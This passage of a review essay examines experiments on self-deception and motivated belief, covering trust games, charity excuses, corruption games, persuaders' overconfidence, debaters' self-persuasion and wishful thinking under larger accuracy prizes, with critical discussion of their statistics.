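The definition of sophistication makes this worse. Players count as sophisticated only if they bet close to 100% on the last form, so the definition guarantees a high revealed belief on that form. It also selects players who took forcing into account, so their bets were likely to rise with forcing on the other forms. The unsophisticated selfish players bet between 42% and 51% on all six forms, as though forcing hardly mattered. But with no forcing, the sophisticated selfish players bet less on their partners than any other group did, so the definition did not raise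 sophisticated players' bets on every form.

The sheet with no forcing gives the cleanest comparison:

| Second movers | Number | Stated | Bet | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, unsophisticated | 10 | 39% | 59% | 20 |
| Generous, sophisticated | 8 | 30% | 55% | 25 |
| Selfish, unsophisticated | 8 | 31% | 43% | 12 |
| Selfish, sophisticated | 15 | 16% | 31% | 15 |

On this sheet the generous players have the larger gap, averaging 22 points against 14 for the selfish players. The comparison is slightly imprecise, because a player who shared on any of the six sheets counts as generous, and at least five of these 18 kept the larger share on this sheet. Still, the generous players had less to excuse, so a wish to look good does not easily explain their gap. The larger gap among selfish players came from a test that added up the gaps from all six sheets, including the gaps that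 forcing had widened.

This also weakens Andreoni and Sanchez's reply to a simpler explanation, that people think harder once money is involved. They argue that careful thought would have changed everybody's answers, not just those of the sophisticated selfish players. But with no forcing, every group's answers did change, and in the same direction. Something about the form may have raised bets generally. If so, it did not affect the first movers in the same way. They filled in similar forms about what they would get back and showed no significant gap.

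The selfish players' answers on this sheet still fit what a liar, or someone with a divided belief, would give. On average they stated 21%, far below the true 39%, but bet 35%, which is close to it. However, if moving from a statement to a bet raised everyone's answers by 15 or 20 points, the selfish players' bets may have been accurate partly by luck. They were also more pessimistic than the generous players, by 13 points in their statements and 22 points in their bets, so betting did not remove the difference. They may have kept the money because they distrusted their partners, or come to distrust their partners because they kept the money.

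### Excuses about a random number

Beliefs about a partner are hard to check because people have different experience of how others behave. *Conveniently pessimistic* (Samad, 2024) avoids this problem by asking about a random number. Online participants received 100 tokens, worth $12, and chose whether to give 50 of them to a charity they had picked from a list. A gift bought the charity a lottery ticket that paid 120 tokens with probability p and otherwise nothing. The participants knew only that a random draw would set p at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, with each value equally likely. Someone who wanted to keep the money could tell herself that p would probably be low and the gift wasted.

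Before submitting their decision, participants guessed the unknown probability p, with no reward for accuracy. Then, in what looked like an unrelated task, they chose between a lottery with the same unknown p and lotteries with known chances, and could win 120 tokens for themselves. Samad dropped eight of the 70 participants for switching back and forth between the unknown lottery and the known ones, which left 62.

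The 35 who gave nothing guessed 42% on average but bet as if p were 48%. This difference was significant at the 5% level on a t-test (p-value 0.036) but not on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages (p-value 0.076). The 27 donors guessed 55% and bet as if p were 52%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two groups' bets did not differ significantly either, so real pessimism about p probably wasn't why some people kept their tokens.

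A few people account for most of the effect. Only ten non-donors had a gap of more than 10 points between their guess and their bet, and nine of them had guessed lower than they bet. If the direction were random, a split that uneven would occur about one time in fifty. Ten donors also had large gaps, but four were towards pessimism and six towards optimism. Some non-donors said afterwards that they would have given if they could have chosen a smaller amount. Everyone who said this had also distorted their guess, so they seem to have used more than one excuse.

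This pattern fits an image motive better than the trust game results do, because here only the people with something to excuse showed a gap. But it is weak evidence of lying. All eleven values were equally likely, so a guess of 30% was as good as a guess of 50%. A non-donor who wrote "30%" and then treated the unknown lottery as an even chance had picked the guess that suited her without saying anything she knew to be false.

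Samad's bets also compare known odds with unknown ones, which many people dislike whatever they believe. That dislike would lower the bets of both donors and non-donors, so it would tend to hide a gap like the non-donors' rather than create one.

### Beliefs that stay distorted when accuracy pays

In *Conveniently Upset*, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) looked for self-serving beliefs by varying how many tokens people could take from someone else. In their "corruption game", an allocator and a seller each began with ten tokens. The allocator decided how many tokens to move between them, while the seller chose whether to accept a bribe, a side payment for selling everybody's tokens at a third of their normal price. Some allocators could take up to eight of the seller's tokens and others only two. The sellers did not know which kind of allocator they faced, so both kinds had the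 same reasons to expect the seller to accept a bribe.

Allocators who could take more tokens took more and thought worse of the sellers. In one version of the game, those who could take eight tokens estimated that 64% of sellers had accepted the bribe, while those who could take two estimated 48%. The estimates differed even though allocators earned a prize for being right. Di Tella and colleagues conclude that people avoid being generous by distorting their beliefs about how generous others are.

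Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019) point out in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* that 66% of the sellers in that version had accepted the bribe. Allocators with the stronger motive to think badly of sellers estimated this share almost exactly, while those who could take little underestimated it. Ging-Jehli and colleagues reran the game in Zurich with 106 allocators, and also paid 55 people who were not playing to estimate the sellers' behaviour. Allocators who could take eight tokens estimated that 47% of sellers took the bribe, and those who could take two estimated 33%. The observers estimated 46%, and the true figure was 42%.

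The same researchers had already run a different game with 240 people, in which one player moved first and could take money from the other, leaving the second player less able to take money in return. Those who took everything expected far more greed from their opponents than those who took less, but they may have taken everything because they expected that greed. As a group, the people with a reason to think badly of their opponents held nearly the same beliefs as neutral observers, and both groups were close to the truth.

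Ging-Jehli and colleagues suggest that people like to think well of anyone they are sharing with, and that a chance to take more weakens this bias without turning it into cynicism. Honest error is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two kinds of allocator, because observers gave much the same estimates whichever kind's instructions they had read. Knowing how much an allocator could take did not change people's view of the sellers, but having the opportunity themselves apparently did. The experiment also undermines a common way of describing the distortion, because when a selfish group thinks worse of others than a generous group does, the generous group may be the biased one.

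The same could be true of the trust game, where the generous players' bets were about 18 points too optimistic. But their statements were close to the truth, and a wish to think well of their partners should have made those too optimistic as well.

### When another way of asking removes the bias

The allocators' beliefs differed even though accuracy earned them money, but they may not have fully adopted those beliefs. They were paid for accurate answers to a direct question about the sellers, and a simple prize may do little to change how people answer such questions. *Experimental evidence on the role of beliefs in prosocial behaviour* (Xue, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Monash University in Australia, reports a test of this possibility that Xue designed with Lata Gangadharan and Philip Grossman.

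Online participants could give 40 cents to a charity, knowing that their gift had only a 10% chance of going through. Across the three main groups, 57% gave. Participants then estimated how many of ten earlier participants had given. One group earned nothing for accuracy, a second earned 40 cents for naming the exact number, and a third filled in a version of the matching-probability list. On each row, they chose between receiving whatever an earlier participant had given (40 cents or nothing) and a lottery with a known chance of winning 40 cents.

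Non-donors put the share of givers at 29% when accuracy earned nothing and at 36% when it earned a simple prize, but this difference was not significant. With the matching list, their estimate rose to 52%. Donors estimated 59%, 63% and 53% in the same three conditions, and these estimates did not differ significantly.

Larger penalties for error can't explain this, because the matching list penalised error less. Suppose the true share is half and someone reports 20%. That mistake cuts her chance of winning from 25% to 4% under the simple prize, but only from 64% to 61% under the matching list. Xue's explanation is that the list makes people think about money rather than about what kind of person they are.

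The list may simply have confused people. With it, donors and non-donors both ended up near 50%, which is what would happen if confused people switched somewhere in the middle. Xue dropped 33 of the 148 people who filled it in because they had switched more than once or in the wrong direction. In a follow-up with 51 people, more than 90% said they had considered how likely an earlier participant was to give. That makes complete confusion unlikely, but people can think about the odds and still drift towards the middle when they are unsure.

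Xue also varied when people answered. In one version, 99 participants estimated how many others had given, for a simple prize, before learning that they too would be asked to give. Those who later refused had estimated 37%, and those who later gave had estimated 60%. So the non-donors did not invent their pessimism to excuse a refusal they had just made. They may have developed it over years of turning down charities, or they may assume that other people are like themselves. Xue argues against the second explanation because it predicts that donors would overestimate giving, and their estimates were about right.

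Donors and non-donors in the trust game might likewise have differed before they made their choices. Andreoni and Sanchez can't rule this out because they asked for beliefs only after the students had acted.

### Lying to observers or reassuring oneself

Andreoni and Sanchez found a gap between statements and bets and concluded that people were lying to observers, while Samad concluded from the same kind of gap that people were protecting their self-image. Samad explains the difference by arguing that people in a trust game care about how they look to others because they have a partner, whereas someone deciding alone about a charity mainly wants to think well of herself. This explanation is not very convincing, because the audience Andreoni and Sanchez have in mind is the experimenter, and Samad's participants also knew that a researcher would read their guesses, even though the website concealed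 their names.

Andreoni and Sanchez disagree with Samad mostly about what it takes to protect a self-image. Andreoni and Sanchez assume that people who deceive themselves will bet according to their false belief, so they count only a fully adopted belief as self-deception. In Samad's account, claiming to be pessimistic is enough, even if the claim has no influence on the person's bets. This is close to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's self-signalling model, in which people reassure themselves with their own words while a more accurate belief guides a disguised bet. If that model is right, a gap between statement and bet does not always mean that the person is lying to others. The 2014 version of the trust-game paper was more cautious, suggesting that the selfish players didn't believe their own lies but calling the question open.

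Making the statements anonymous would help show whether people were lying for the experimenter's benefit. Second movers could write their estimates on unmarked slips and drop them into one of two boxes, one for those who had shared and one for those who had not. Researchers could then compare each group's average statement with its average bet without knowing who wrote which estimate. If the selfish group's statements rose to match its bets, its members had probably been lying for the experimenter's benefit. If the statements stayed low, people were either reassuring themselves or answering out of habit.

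A second change would be to remove the disguise while keeping the bet private. Half of the players would be told that their choices show what they think of their partner. A liar without an audience would have no reason to bet differently, but someone who needs reassurance might, because the bet would now mean admitting what they believe. Xue ran a similar experiment, telling 128 people that the list was about how likely others were to give. Non-donors' estimates were still well above those of people who earned nothing for accuracy, and did not differ significantly from those on the disguised list. This counts somewhat against the self-signalling account, particularly as only 40 cents was at stake, so a comforting answer would have cost very little. The result isn't decisive, because a researcher could still see the answers, and the format may have pulled people's estimates towards the middle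 with or without the disguise.

Neither change would show whether the motive had distorted the bet as well. To find that out, researchers have to control when people acquire the motive, as Babcock and colleagues did in their lawsuit experiment. Someone who learns the facts before acquiring the motive can still lie about them, but the motive can't have affected how she first understood them. A liar's disguised bets should be the same whether the facts or the motive came first, while a self-deceiver's should be more distorted when the motive came first. Charitable giving is a poor subject for this test because people may have been adjusting their opinions about it for years. The test would work better with facts that participants first learn in the laboratory, such as the details of a case they will have to argue.

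## Experiments that pay persuaders for accurate beliefs

If Dana's motive has distorted both what she says and how she bets, we can detect the distortion only by comparing her beliefs with those of colleagues who have the same evidence but no reason to think badly of Luis. Such colleagues are hard to find, because people without that motive may also have seen different things or be more trusting by nature. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the motive at random. They show everyone the same evidence, give half of them a reason to persuade somebody, and pay everyone for reporting accurate beliefs in private.

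Random assignment gives the two groups, on average, the same abilities, outlook and honest errors. So if the beliefs persuaders report when paid for accuracy lean towards the position they have to argue, either the motive to persuade or something that came with it must have shifted those beliefs. A liar has little reason to repeat her lie in a private answer that pays for accuracy, so ordinary lying should leave the two groups' answers alike. If persuaders fully believe the position they argue, the answers should differ, even if every persuader's words match her bets. If their belief is divided, the answers could be alike or different, depending on whether an accurate answer would feel like an admission.

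The method needs many people, because beliefs vary widely for reasons unrelated to the motive. If answers have a standard deviation of σ within each group, the difference between the averages of two groups of n people has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With 144 people in each group and a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, the standard error is 2.1 points. The motive then has to move the average by about 4 points before researchers can tell its effect from chance.

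### Overconfidence in people with someone to convince

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2017), Schwardmann and van der Weele gave 288 people in Munich a 15-question intelligence test without telling them how they had done, and placed them in anonymous groups of four. Half of the participants, the "contestants", then learned that they would have short face-to-face interviews with "employers" and would earn 15 euros if a randomly chosen employer rated them among the top two in their group. The other half would later play the employers, but did not yet know about the interviews. Everyone then reported their estimated chance of being in the top two, using the matching-probability method with a prize of 3 euros.

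Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so accurate beliefs would have averaged 50%. The control group averaged 57.8% and the contestants 62.0%. On these figures, the prospect of persuading someone accounts for about a third of the contestants' overconfidence.

This first result was fragile. Its p-value was 0.049, and it is no longer significant without one member of the control group, who reported a 5% chance. But Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 new people, 100 of whom knew about the interviews when they reported their beliefs. Those 100 averaged 60.8% and the others 54.4%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p-value 0.006). Across all 688 people in both experiments, the effect is about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 9.

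The contestants also lied in their interviews. In each interview, they spoke a single sentence giving the probability that they were in the top two. Their private beliefs by then averaged 58%, but the regression that Schwardmann and van der Weele report implies that the contestants announced about 74% on average. Comparing statements with bets would have detected this exaggeration of about 16 points, but not the smaller distortion already in the bets.

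The contestants may not have believed everything they reported in private. Someone who thought her chance was 58% and reported 62% lost only a quarter of a cent on average, so she had little financial reason not to match her private answer to what she was about to say aloud. Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for this by asking the contestants again after the interviews, this time without payment. Of 200 contestants, 48 repeated exactly the number they had last announced. The interviews had not raised these contestants' earlier paid answers significantly more than the others', but the standard error of that comparison was 7 points, larger than the whole effect, so the test could easily have missed a wish to look consistent.

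Alternatively, the contestants may have been hoping rather than preparing to persuade, since with 15 euros at stake it was more pleasant to think that they had done well. To separate the two motives, Schwardmann and van der Weele paid people to predict how contestants from the first experiment had fared. News of the interviews had a larger effect on the beliefs of people who thought that private confidence helped there, although this was only marginally significant. People who thought that real ability helped showed no such pattern, which is evidence, though not strong, that hope was not the motive.

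Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, varied the order of two tasks instead. About 600 Americans took a 30-question general-knowledge test online. Half first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then earned money for estimating their results accurately. The other half made the estimates first, not knowing that an essay would follow. Those who wrote first thought they had beaten 73% of the other participants, compared with 70% for those who estimated first.

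Both groups were far too optimistic about their rank, and the essay made this worse. They underestimated their scores, but the essay made these estimates more accurate. Those who wrote first were too low by 0.6 questions on average, and the others by 1.4. As with the allocators in Ging-Jehli and colleagues' experiment, the group with the motive was more accurate. In a repeat with 100 Australian students, those who wrote first overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions, while the others underestimated theirs by 1.6.

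The order of the tasks also affects how to interpret the result. The Munich contestants reported their beliefs before trying to persuade anyone, whereas the essay writers in Soldà and colleagues' experiment had just spent several minutes making the case for themselves. They may have wanted to stand by it.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

In many university debating tournaments, the organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion and give the team 15 minutes to prepare. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) used this random assignment to study 473 debaters from 58 countries, who argued 19 motions at four tournaments. Two were in person in 2019, in Munich and Rotterdam, and two were online during the pandemic. The debaters were experienced and badly wanted to win. They also knew that chance had picked their side, so they had no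 reason to take the assignment as a hint that their side was right, as people might reasonably do when a researcher asks them to defend a claim in an ordinary experiment.

The debaters answered questions after preparing but before speaking, and again after the hour-long debate. Some questions concerned facts that would help one side. For example, for a motion regretting free movement within the EU, one question was whether more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the passport-free Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also gave the probability that their side of the motion would win at least half of the debates going on in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in themselves. Finally, they divided up to 10 euros of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one whose cause fitted one side of the motion.

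For the first two measures, the researchers paid for accuracy using a version of the quadratic rule in which a more accurate report raised the chance of winning a fixed prize.

The table gives the average difference between those arguing for a motion and those arguing against it, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means debaters leaned towards their own side.

| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate |
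|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs, in percentage points | 7.2 (1.1) | 5.1 (1.3) |
| Confidence in the side, in percentage points | 5.9 (1.0) | 7.9 (1.3), online only |
| Donations, in steps on a nine-step scale | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.20 (0.10) |

At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides held the same factual beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect averages 0.18 standard deviations over the three measures, about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. They suspect that the laboratory effects are larger because journals favor large effects and laboratory researchers pick topics on which people are easy to sway. They also note that a replication of Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiment found effects about half as large as the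 original.

An hour of hearing the other side did not bring the debaters together. The gap in factual beliefs shrank by about 2 points and the gap in confidence grew by about 1, but chance could explain either change. The debaters had been listening, since those online could list 3.5 arguments for the opposing side afterwards, up from 2.8. The debates did reduce political differences in belief. Debaters whose politics fitted a motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that supported it before the debate, but only 1.4 points more inclined afterwards. Many debaters had to argue against their own politics, so the speeches reinforced the disagreement between assigned sides but not the political one.

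On the second day, the online debaters answered the same factual questions they had answered at the start of the tournament, and their answers still leaned 4.1 points towards the sides they had argued. A wish to be consistent with their first answers would have worked against this effect. A wish to please the researchers does not explain the main result either. About 19% of the debaters who guessed at the study's purpose came close, and leaving them out reduces the gap in factual beliefs only from 7.2 to 6.9 points.

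The gap in factual beliefs was 4 points among debaters with more than the median number of years in debating and 10 points among the rest, but the more experienced debaters' confidence was just as biased. Adjudicators at the online tournaments expected the bias in confidence. They predicted a 7.7-point gap, and the actual gap was about 7.

### Whether the donations moved

Donations come closest to a disguised bet because debaters chose where some money should go without being asked what they believed. In the first version of the study, Schwardmann and colleagues (2019) reported that debaters shifted donations towards charities that fitted their side. That version covered only the two tournaments held in person. The abstract published in 2022 mentions factual beliefs and confidence, but not donations.

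The full data explain the change. Before the debates, the in-person debaters leaned towards their side's charity by 0.28 of a step, which was barely significant, while the online debaters leaned very slightly the other way. The combined estimate of 0.10 is no larger than its standard error, so there was no clear effect on donations before the debates. After the debates, the combined estimate was 0.20 of a step, which was significant but worth only about 20 cents.

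Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the online debaters paid less attention to the donation question because it came last, was the most complicated, and had to be answered in a hurry. That would explain why a small effect appeared after the debates, when the debaters had more time. But debaters' politics affected donations before the debate, by 0.38 of a step across all four tournaments, so the question could detect a real difference in attitude.

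The weak result supports only limited conclusions, because a debater can come to believe a convenient statistic without caring more about a campaign group, and giving away the researchers' money costs her nothing. Still, there is little evidence that debaters' new beliefs influenced anything beyond their answers to direct questions.

### Ten times the prize

At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly set the prize for each accurate answer at 5 or 50 euros and displayed it beside the question. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the drop was not significant. The 2022 abstract describes the effects as robust to the larger prize. That is reasonable for factual beliefs, but the confidence data are compatible with anything from no change to the bias disappearing completely.

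In the trade-off model, where the best distortion is a/s, a prize ten times as large should shrink a distortion to a tenth of its size. For factual beliefs, the distortion would fall from 7.5 points to less than 1. The 95% confidence interval allows a fall of at most 5.4 points, so the data are evidence against this prediction. But the debaters saw the prize only after they had prepared. If their beliefs had already settled by then, the model predicts no change, which is roughly what happened.

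Even with the larger prize, misreporting a belief cost little. A gap of 8 points means each side had moved by about 4. Reporting a probability 4 points away from what one believes reduces the chance of winning by 0.16 percentage points, which is worth 8 cents when the prize is 50 euros. Each debater also received payment for only one answer at each prize level. A debater who felt some loyalty to her side could therefore have knowingly skewed her answers and lost almost no money.

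### One-sided evidence

Debaters spend most of their preparation time looking for arguments for their own side and come up with nearly one more argument for it than against it. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. These estimates assume that nothing else affects both the arguments a debater finds and what she believes, which is hard to check.

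If the imbalance does matter, it is unclear whether the debaters deceived themselves. They may have misjudged the evidence because they forgot to allow for having searched on only one side. Someone with no stake in the debate who was assigned to list arguments for one side might come to favor it just as much. Comparing debaters with such people would separate the effect of wanting to win from the effect of researching one side. This problem is smaller in the Munich experiment, because the contestants reported their beliefs soon after hearing about the interviews and had no case to research.

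Soldà and colleagues studied the search for evidence more directly. Some participants could choose ten test questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. In the online study, those about to write an essay had got 80% of their chosen questions right, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their results. Soldà and colleagues interpret this difference as a biased search by the persuaders.

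But the online persuaders had also got about 80% of the whole test right, so the questions they chose for feedback were representative. The other group had picked unusually hard questions, which is a sensible way to estimate a score because people learn little from checking answers they are already sure of. This suggests that the online persuaders failed to look for unflattering evidence more than they sought out flattering evidence. Only the laboratory persuaders chose questions on which they had done clearly better than on the whole test, by 12 percentage points.

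Soldà and colleagues also expected the essay to distort beliefs more when people could choose their own feedback. The effect on estimated scores was somewhat larger in that condition, but the difference was not significant.

### Whether confidence makes people persuasive

Von Hippel and Trivers's theory requires that believing a flattering story makes it easier to convince others of it. Confident people may be persuasive for other reasons, such as good looks or experience, so Schwardmann and van der Weele needed to change people's confidence at random. Before the interviews, the computer showed each contestant a ball from a virtual urn, which held 15 black balls and 5 red ones if she was in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red if she was not. A black ball was therefore good news, but on average one contestant in four got a misleading colour. Among contestants of the same true rank, chance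 alone determined who saw a black ball.

Employers rated contestants who saw a black ball 5.7 percentage points higher, once the analysis controlled for true rank. This works out to about 0.3 points for each extra point of private confidence. The effect remained when the analysis also controlled for the number the contestant announced, which suggests that employers picked up something in her voice or manner.

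In a third of the sessions, the employers first took a three-minute course in spotting lies, and confidence did not seem to help. But only 7 of the 48 contestants in these sessions had received a misleading ball, too few to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

These results show that confidence helps, but not that self-deception does, because the confidence came from a coloured ball. The follow-up experiment tested self-deception more directly by telling half of the contestants about the interviews before they reported their beliefs and the other half afterwards. The first group did no better in the interviews. However, the two groups were almost equally confident by the end, probably because the second group became more confident once they heard about the interviews, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the distortion helped.

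Soldà and colleagues estimated that each extra question people thought they had got right raised reviewers' guesses of their score by about 0.6. This estimate assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing people's confidence. That is a strong assumption because one group wrote the essay after being paid to assess its own performance carefully, and may have written more modestly or with less energy for that reason alone. In the published abstract, Soldà and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

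The debating tournaments add little evidence. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side before the tournament got slightly higher marks from adjudicators, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

### People on the receiving end

*The ego is no fool* (Burro and Castagnetti, 2024) reports no motivated belief formation in strategic interactions. This is compatible with the experiments above because it studied the people being persuaded, not the persuaders. In Peru, 317 participants took an intelligence test that ranked them from 1 to 10. Another player, who knew each participant's rank, sent them a message about it. In one version of the game, this sender earned more the higher the participant guessed their own rank to be, and so had a reason to flatter. In another version, the sender earned more from a low guess. Participants earned most by guessing correctly, and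 they knew the sender's incentives. For comparison, some played the same game about a rank that the computer had drawn at random.

Participants moved their guesses up by more than two places when a sender who gained from high guesses told them that they ranked better than they had thought. But they moved their guesses up just as much when the rank was only a random number. Over both versions of the game, the average guess was 4.93 for the intelligence rank and 4.99 for the random rank. Burro and Castagnetti calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.71 places, so they could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

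Their participants had nobody to convince, so the result doesn't test the persuasion motive. It is evidence against the simpler idea that people will believe anything pleasant about themselves whenever somebody offers them an excuse, though even this may depend on the details of the game. Burro and Castagnetti point out that Hagenbach and Saucet ran a similar game in which senders could be vague but could not lie. When those senders gained from low guesses, participants were less sceptical of messages about their own intelligence than of messages about a random number.

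More recent work suggests that competition can keep people overconfident even when they have no wish to deceive. According to FernUni's *competition and confidence*, a summary of a project at a Swiss distance-learning university, overconfidence persisted where people had strategic reasons to seem able and disappeared where they did not. One cause was that people who won because nobody competed against them became more confident, as though they had beaten a real opponent. Someone with no interest in the outcome could misread the evidence in the same way.

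### From the group to the individual

A difference between two averages reveals little about any one person. In the Munich experiments, an average shift of 6 points could mean that every contestant moved by 6 points, or that one in five moved by 30 and the others did not move. The shift is also small compared with the usual differences between people. A randomly chosen contestant will be more confident than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the interviews had made no difference. A contestant who gives herself an 80% chance may be self-deceived or may be good at the test.

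To find out, one would need to know what she would have believed without the motive. Debaters allow a rough estimate because they argue different sides of different motions. But a single debater's answers about facts have a standard deviation of around 30 points. By the formula at the start of this section, she would have to argue about 150 motions on each side before a personal bias of 7 points stood out from the noise. No debater argued more than five motions in the rounds the researchers studied.

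The difference also does not show that the persuaders had fully adopted their beliefs. In all three sets of experiments, the paid questions were openly about the disputed belief. In the self-signalling model, someone with a divided belief will also give the comforting answer to an open question if the prize is small, and the persuaders here risked only a few cents. Schwardmann and van der Weele describe "self-deception" as a metaphor and say that they have not shown that anyone held two contradictory beliefs at once. Their contestants may just have failed to take in the bad news about themselves.

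A stronger test would combine randomly assigned motives with disguised bets. Contestants could choose between being paid by a lottery and being paid according to their group's results, on a form that never mentioned their opinion of themselves. If those who expected interviews still bet more on their own performance than the control group did, the distortion would have affected choices they had no reason to treat as statements about themselves. Even then, researchers would know only the average effect, because they can't retest a contestant as if she had never heard about the interviews. They can do this with a language model in a debate by rerunning it without the motive.

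## Experiments that raise the price of wishful error

At the debating tournaments, a prize ten times as large did not change the gap in factual beliefs, but the debaters saw it late and risked only a few cents. Other experimenters have announced the prize earlier or asked questions where a wrong answer could cost several dollars. If people trade accuracy against comfort, their bias should shrink as errors become more expensive. If they are lying, the bias should disappear once the prize is worth more to them than the lie. In most of these experiments, the bias neither shrank nor disappeared.

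### Good news that competes with accuracy

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested their self-signalling model on 85 Princeton students who did not know Korean script. The students sorted 100 Korean characters into "male-like" and "female-like", earning 2 cents each time they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then classified the same characters in a new order, guessing the sex of each one before it appeared. They earned 2 cents for a correct guess and 2 cents for a correct classification, and learned their results only at the end.

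Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that she had earlier called female. If she now calls it male, she can reassure herself that her guess was right. But she has no financial reason to lie, because the earlier group's majority decides whether the guess was right. Changing her answer can't earn her anything for the guess and may lose her the 2 cents for classification.

Before this second round, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also promised $40 to the three best performers. The bonus rewarded accurate classification for some students and accurate guesses for others. People sometimes change their minds for no particular reason, so the researchers compared changes that confirmed a guess with changes that contradicted one. When the bonus rewarded classification, confirming changes made up 18.3% of trials and contradicting changes 11.7%, a difference of 6.6 points. When it rewarded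 guesses, the figures were 23.4% and 8.6%, a difference of 14.8 points.

The self-signalling model predicts this pattern, but the experiment changed two things at once: one group had more to gain from accurate classification, and the other had more to gain from good news about its guesses. We therefore can't tell whether a higher price for error reduced the bias. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, add that people may tend to confirm what they have just predicted. That could explain why some bias remained when the bonus rewarded classification, but it doesn't easily explain why the bias more than doubled when the bonus rewarded guesses.

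The students also rated their confidence in each classification. Those with a moderate bias, who confirmed 63% of their guesses, became more confident after confirming one. The most biased students confirmed 76% of theirs, did so quickly, and gained no confidence from it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that these students were partly aware of what they were doing, because nobody can guess a random order correctly three times out of four. In their model, the moderately biased students took their own answers at face value and the most biased students discounted them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure awareness directly.

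The most biased students had been the most accurate group in the first round, when they classified 66.2% of the characters correctly, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second. At 2 cents per answer, the drop cost them about 7 cents.

### Larger prizes that left the bias in place

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) separately varied the payment for accuracy. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of what he described as wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later day. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, and "bakers" earned more if it turned out low. Both groups could also earn an accuracy bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session, and they knew the maximum before they saw the charts.

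On a scale from £4,000 to £16,000, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did. The gap was £298 with the £1 bonus, £560 with the £2 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus. This increase could easily be due to chance. But under the trade-off model, the gap should have been only a fifth as large with £5 as with £1, and the observed pattern differed significantly from that prediction (p = 0.014).

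Deliberate misreporting probably hid some of the bias. A farmer who dislikes risk can insure herself by predicting a low price, because she then collects the bonus when her wheat sells for little. Mayraz left out 13 students who admitted to misreporting their predictions, and including them reduces the overall gap to £390.

This result warrants caution. Mayraz paid each student for only one of 12 charts, so a small error on any one chart cost little, even with the £5 bonus. Engelmann and colleagues also report that when Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez repeated the experiment, they found apparent pessimism instead.

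Simmons and Massey (2012) made wishful error more expensive in *Is Optimism Real?*. They asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of one game, and about half predicted a game involving their favourite team. A correct prediction earned a gift certificate of either $5 or $50, and fans had to type out the amount before predicting. A fan who privately gives her team a 40% chance and picks it anyway gives up $1 on average with the small prize and $10 with the large one. Many people might give up $1 to be loyal, but $10 is a lot to give up for an answer on a web survey.

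With $5 at stake, 81.0% of these fans picked their own team, compared with 75.7% when $50 was at stake. If they had all followed the bookmakers, only about 55% would have done so, because about 55% supported the team that bookmakers favoured. Fans therefore picked their own team too often by about 26 points with the small prize and 21 with the large one. The bias clearly persisted with the large prize. The fall was not statistically significant, and with groups of this size, the true fall could have been anywhere from nothing to about 13 points.

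Simmons and Massey also separately analyzed 313 "true believers", who said in follow-up questions that they genuinely expected their pick to win and had tried hard to be accurate. They were also biased, though somewhat less. This adds little to the evidence that participants weren't lying about their predictions, because the follow-up answers were unpaid. Loyalty may lead a fan both to pick her team and to say she believes it will win.

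Experience did not reduce the fans' optimism either. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected predictions every week of the 2008 season and found that optimism about favourite teams was as strong after four months as after four weeks. The fans saw the results as they came in and, according to Pacific Standard's *Hope Springs Eternal for NFL Fans*, could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy.

### Patterns that threaten a shock or a loss

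Engelmann and colleagues increased the prize by much larger factors. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted left or right. Before each block of trials, they learned which tilt was dangerous. If a pattern tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a painful electric shock a few seconds later, whatever they answered. They identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones, so they seem to have leaned towards seeing what they hoped to see. They also knew beforehand whether a good answer could win them 1 euro or 20, but this made no significant difference to the bias.

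In three online experiments, the threat was a loss of money. In the first, people were less accurate on patterns that could cost them money, by 16.6 points when the prize was 10 pence and by 17.0 points when it was £8. The other two experiments compared prizes of 5 pence and £10, and neither found that the larger prize clearly reduced this gap overall. People noticed the larger prizes, because they took longer to answer and said they concentrated more.

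Lying is an unlikely explanation because the answers could not prevent a shock or a loss. In the online experiments, 81% of participants correctly said afterwards that their answers could not do this, and they were about as biased as the rest. The bias also cost participants money. With £8 at stake, they identified 60% of the threatening patterns correctly, compared with 71% of patterns when they could not lose anything. When a threatening pattern determined the payment, this difference cost them 87 pence on average, or about ten minutes' pay on the website that recruited them. The same bias made them more accurate on harmless patterns, but a person who answers against her own best judgement should still expect to earn less.

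One could try to save the trade-off model by assuming that it takes mental effort to distort what one has seen. Engelmann and colleagues include this effort in their version of the model, which predicts that

bias = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ).

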